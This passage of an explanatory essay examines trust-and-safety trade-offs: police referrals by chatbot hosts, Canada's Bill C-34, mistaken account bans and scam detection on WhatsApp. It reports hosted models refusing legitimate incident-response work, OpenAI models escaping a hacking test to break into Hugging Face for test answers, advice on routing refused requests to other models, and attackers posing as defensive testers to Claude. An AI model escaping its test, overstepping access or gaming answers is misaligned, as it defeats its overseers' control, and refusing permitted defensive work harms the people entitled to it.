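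OpenAI has since changed its rules. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company had started revising its criteria months before her letter, but she did not say whether it had applied the new ones to accounts it had already banned. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

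The law has changed more slowly. In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user says they intend to hurt themselves or someone else, and to direct them to a crisis service with a person available at that moment. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* adds that a new regulator would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP about someone who may kill or seriously harm another person. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says the regulator could impose penalties of up to the greater of C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. For the most serious offences, courts could impose fines of up to the greater of C$20 million or 5% of that revenue. The law firm thinks it could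 take years for all the provisions to come into force. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that in early December the bill was still before a parliamentary committee, which will consider amendments in the new year.

American law already requires online services to report sexual images of children when they find them, and lets them warn the police when someone's life is in danger. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to tell the police if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The act was written mainly for companies that store what users post, so it is less clear how the duty applies to chatbots.

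### The case against reporting widely

Attackers are very rare among a chatbot's users, so a broader reporting rule mostly adds reports of innocent people. Suppose a host has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning serious violence. Under a narrow rule, it reports 40 of them and one innocent user in 100,000, or about 1,000 innocent people. Under a broader rule, it reports 60 of them and one innocent user in 10,000, or about 10,000 innocent people.

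| Reporting rule (illustrative) | Attackers reported | Innocent users reported | Innocent users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 | 1,000 | 25 |
| Broad | 60 | 10,000 | 167 |
| Added by the broader rule | 20 | 9,000 | 450 |

Some of those innocent users will be novelists, and others will be people frightened by their own thoughts who have told nobody else about them. A visit from armed police could harm them, and other people may stop confiding in chatbots once they know that doing so might lead to such a visit. A person who is planning an attack can switch to a privately run open-weight model, where nobody else will see the warning signs.

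Large fines may push companies towards reporting too much. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an Epoch Times article published by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, objects to making chatbot companies intermediaries between users and the police. It argues that unclear duties and heavy penalties encourage companies to protect themselves first. A company that faces a fine for missing an attacker but none for causing a needless police visit has the opposite problem to Meta's and will act too readily.

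This is a strong argument against sending automated alerts straight to the police. It is weaker when trained reviewers have already read the conversations and ruled out the novelists, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2025. If British Columbia's allegation is true, the reviewers had identified this account as one of the few worth reporting.

The police can also check a referral against information that the host does not have, such as earlier calls to the same address or a firearms licence. The referral and these records may each mean little alone but could together justify a visit, much as a shared payment card makes a flagged account more suspicious. Officers could still decide not to visit. Nobody can know whether one telephone call could have prevented the attack, as the province claims, without knowing what the police would have done next.

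### Defenders blocked by safeguards

Hosts also refuse some legitimate requests, and these refusals affect far more people than police referrals do. Security staff investigating an attack have to study the attacker's commands and malware, and a model may refuse to help because the material looks harmful. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, calls the resulting delay a "safety penalty" that attackers do not face.

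Its main example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the important details. AI agents had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend, and the company wanted a model to reconstruct them from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company.

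At the time, nobody at Hugging Face knew whose agents these were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they were its models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face to find the test answers. For the test, OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse, so they faced fewer safeguards than the people investigating them.

Cisco Talos says that having to switch models delayed the response. Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost, and Talos gives no figures for how often hosted models refuse security staff, but advises security teams to measure this themselves. Talos also suggests that teams get around refusals by running their own model, renting computing for a model they have chosen, or automatically sending refused requests to a second model. Companies in the same industry could also pay for a shared model, though they would have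 to agree on its rules and might all need it during the same attack.

*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports broader conclusions that others drew from the case. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says there is no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones will do. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says a company under attack can't risk a host flagging its account. Hugging Face is more moderate in its own report, writing that the incident "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

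Hosts have good reason to doubt users who say their work is defensive. The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. A host that accepted this explanation from everyone would help attackers too. It can't learn much more from the request itself, because attackers and defenders may submit the same malware.

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme and inviting other defenders to apply. This should help companies that join before an attack, but Hugging Face was already analysing the break-in with its own models when OpenAI contacted it. If the models that refused were Anthropic's, access to OpenAI's would not have stopped the refusals. A company may need approval from several hosts, and a small hospital with no security department will probably not have applied to any. Uren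 (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, cites this gap in access as one reason not to ban foreign open-weight models. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a private model before they need it.

### Accounts closed by mistake

A mistaken ban can harm a customer more than a refusal does, because the customer can lose years of records rather than one answer. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's infected groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account. He lost his email, his photos and his phone number, which was also through Google. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

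Such a ban is especially harmful because one company provides so many services. Google can protect all of them by closing one account, which is an advantage against a criminal, but an innocent customer loses access to all of them at once. Google could instead have blocked the pictures and left the email account open during an appeal.

The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU some protection. Social networks and other online platforms must explain a ban, accept free appeals for at least six months, and not leave appeal decisions entirely to software. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision does not bind the platform. The act has no equivalent appeal rules for services that are not online platforms, so if a model host closes a programmer's account, the programmer may have only the host's own appeal form.

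A good explanation can also help abusers, so Bursztein advised telling senders as little as possible about why a message failed. But an honest customer needs this information to correct a mistake. An operator could instead show the evidence to an independent reviewer, who could check the decision without teaching the customer how detection works.

AI makes appeals harder to judge too. Consultants whom Meta hired to study its Chinese advertisers said that fraudsters use AI to produce false documents in case Meta asks for proof of identity. A reviewer can no longer assume that a neatly scanned business licence took much effort to forge. The operator may therefore have to rely more on how the account behaved before the ban, which favours long-standing customers over new ones.

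### Encrypted messages

Some operators have made sure they can't read their users' messages. WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages. WhatsApp can still see when someone registered an account, which accounts it contacts and when, and which groups it joins. If a user reports someone, the app sends WhatsApp a few of that person's latest messages.

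This is enough to catch some large operations. In August 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp had banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of that year, and that it had caught accounts before the centres could use them. Accounts caught that early had sent no scam messages, so WhatsApp must have relied on other evidence, such as how the accounts were registered or their connections to known scammers. Facebook's SynchroTrap also did not need to read what users wrote.

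The total averages about 38,000 accounts a day, but it does not show how many bans were mistaken or how soon scammers replaced the accounts. It is also hard to compare with Meta's internal estimate that its users faced 22 billion scam attempts a day in late 2024, excluding scam advertisements. That estimate covers other Meta services and counts attempts, of which one account can make thousands.

Rewording messages with AI doesn't help scammers evade a detector that never sees the text. Scammers still have to contact many strangers, and a new account that messages 300 people in a day stands out however the messages are worded. But a delivery company may also message 300 strangers in a day, and without the text WhatsApp has fewer ways to distinguish it from a scammer. When a scammer spends months on one victim, the account's activity also looks much like that of a friend.

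The phone can read the messages, so it could run a small model that warns its owner about a likely scam and sends nothing to the operator. This protects privacy but prevents comparison between users, because the phone has access only to its owner's conversations. If the owner then chooses to report the scammer, the operator gets evidence it can use to protect others.

Canada's bill covers conversations with chatbots but excludes private messaging to preserve privacy. Investigators may still find a scam where it enters or leaves the encrypted conversation. In March 2025 American prosecutors announced that the FBI had seized $214 million from a fraud that pushed victims into buying overpriced Chinese shares. The fake investment advisers recruited victims through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta could read, before persuading them in WhatsApp groups that were closed to it.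 Meta told Reuters that it had cooperated with the police and removed thousands of accounts involved in the scheme.
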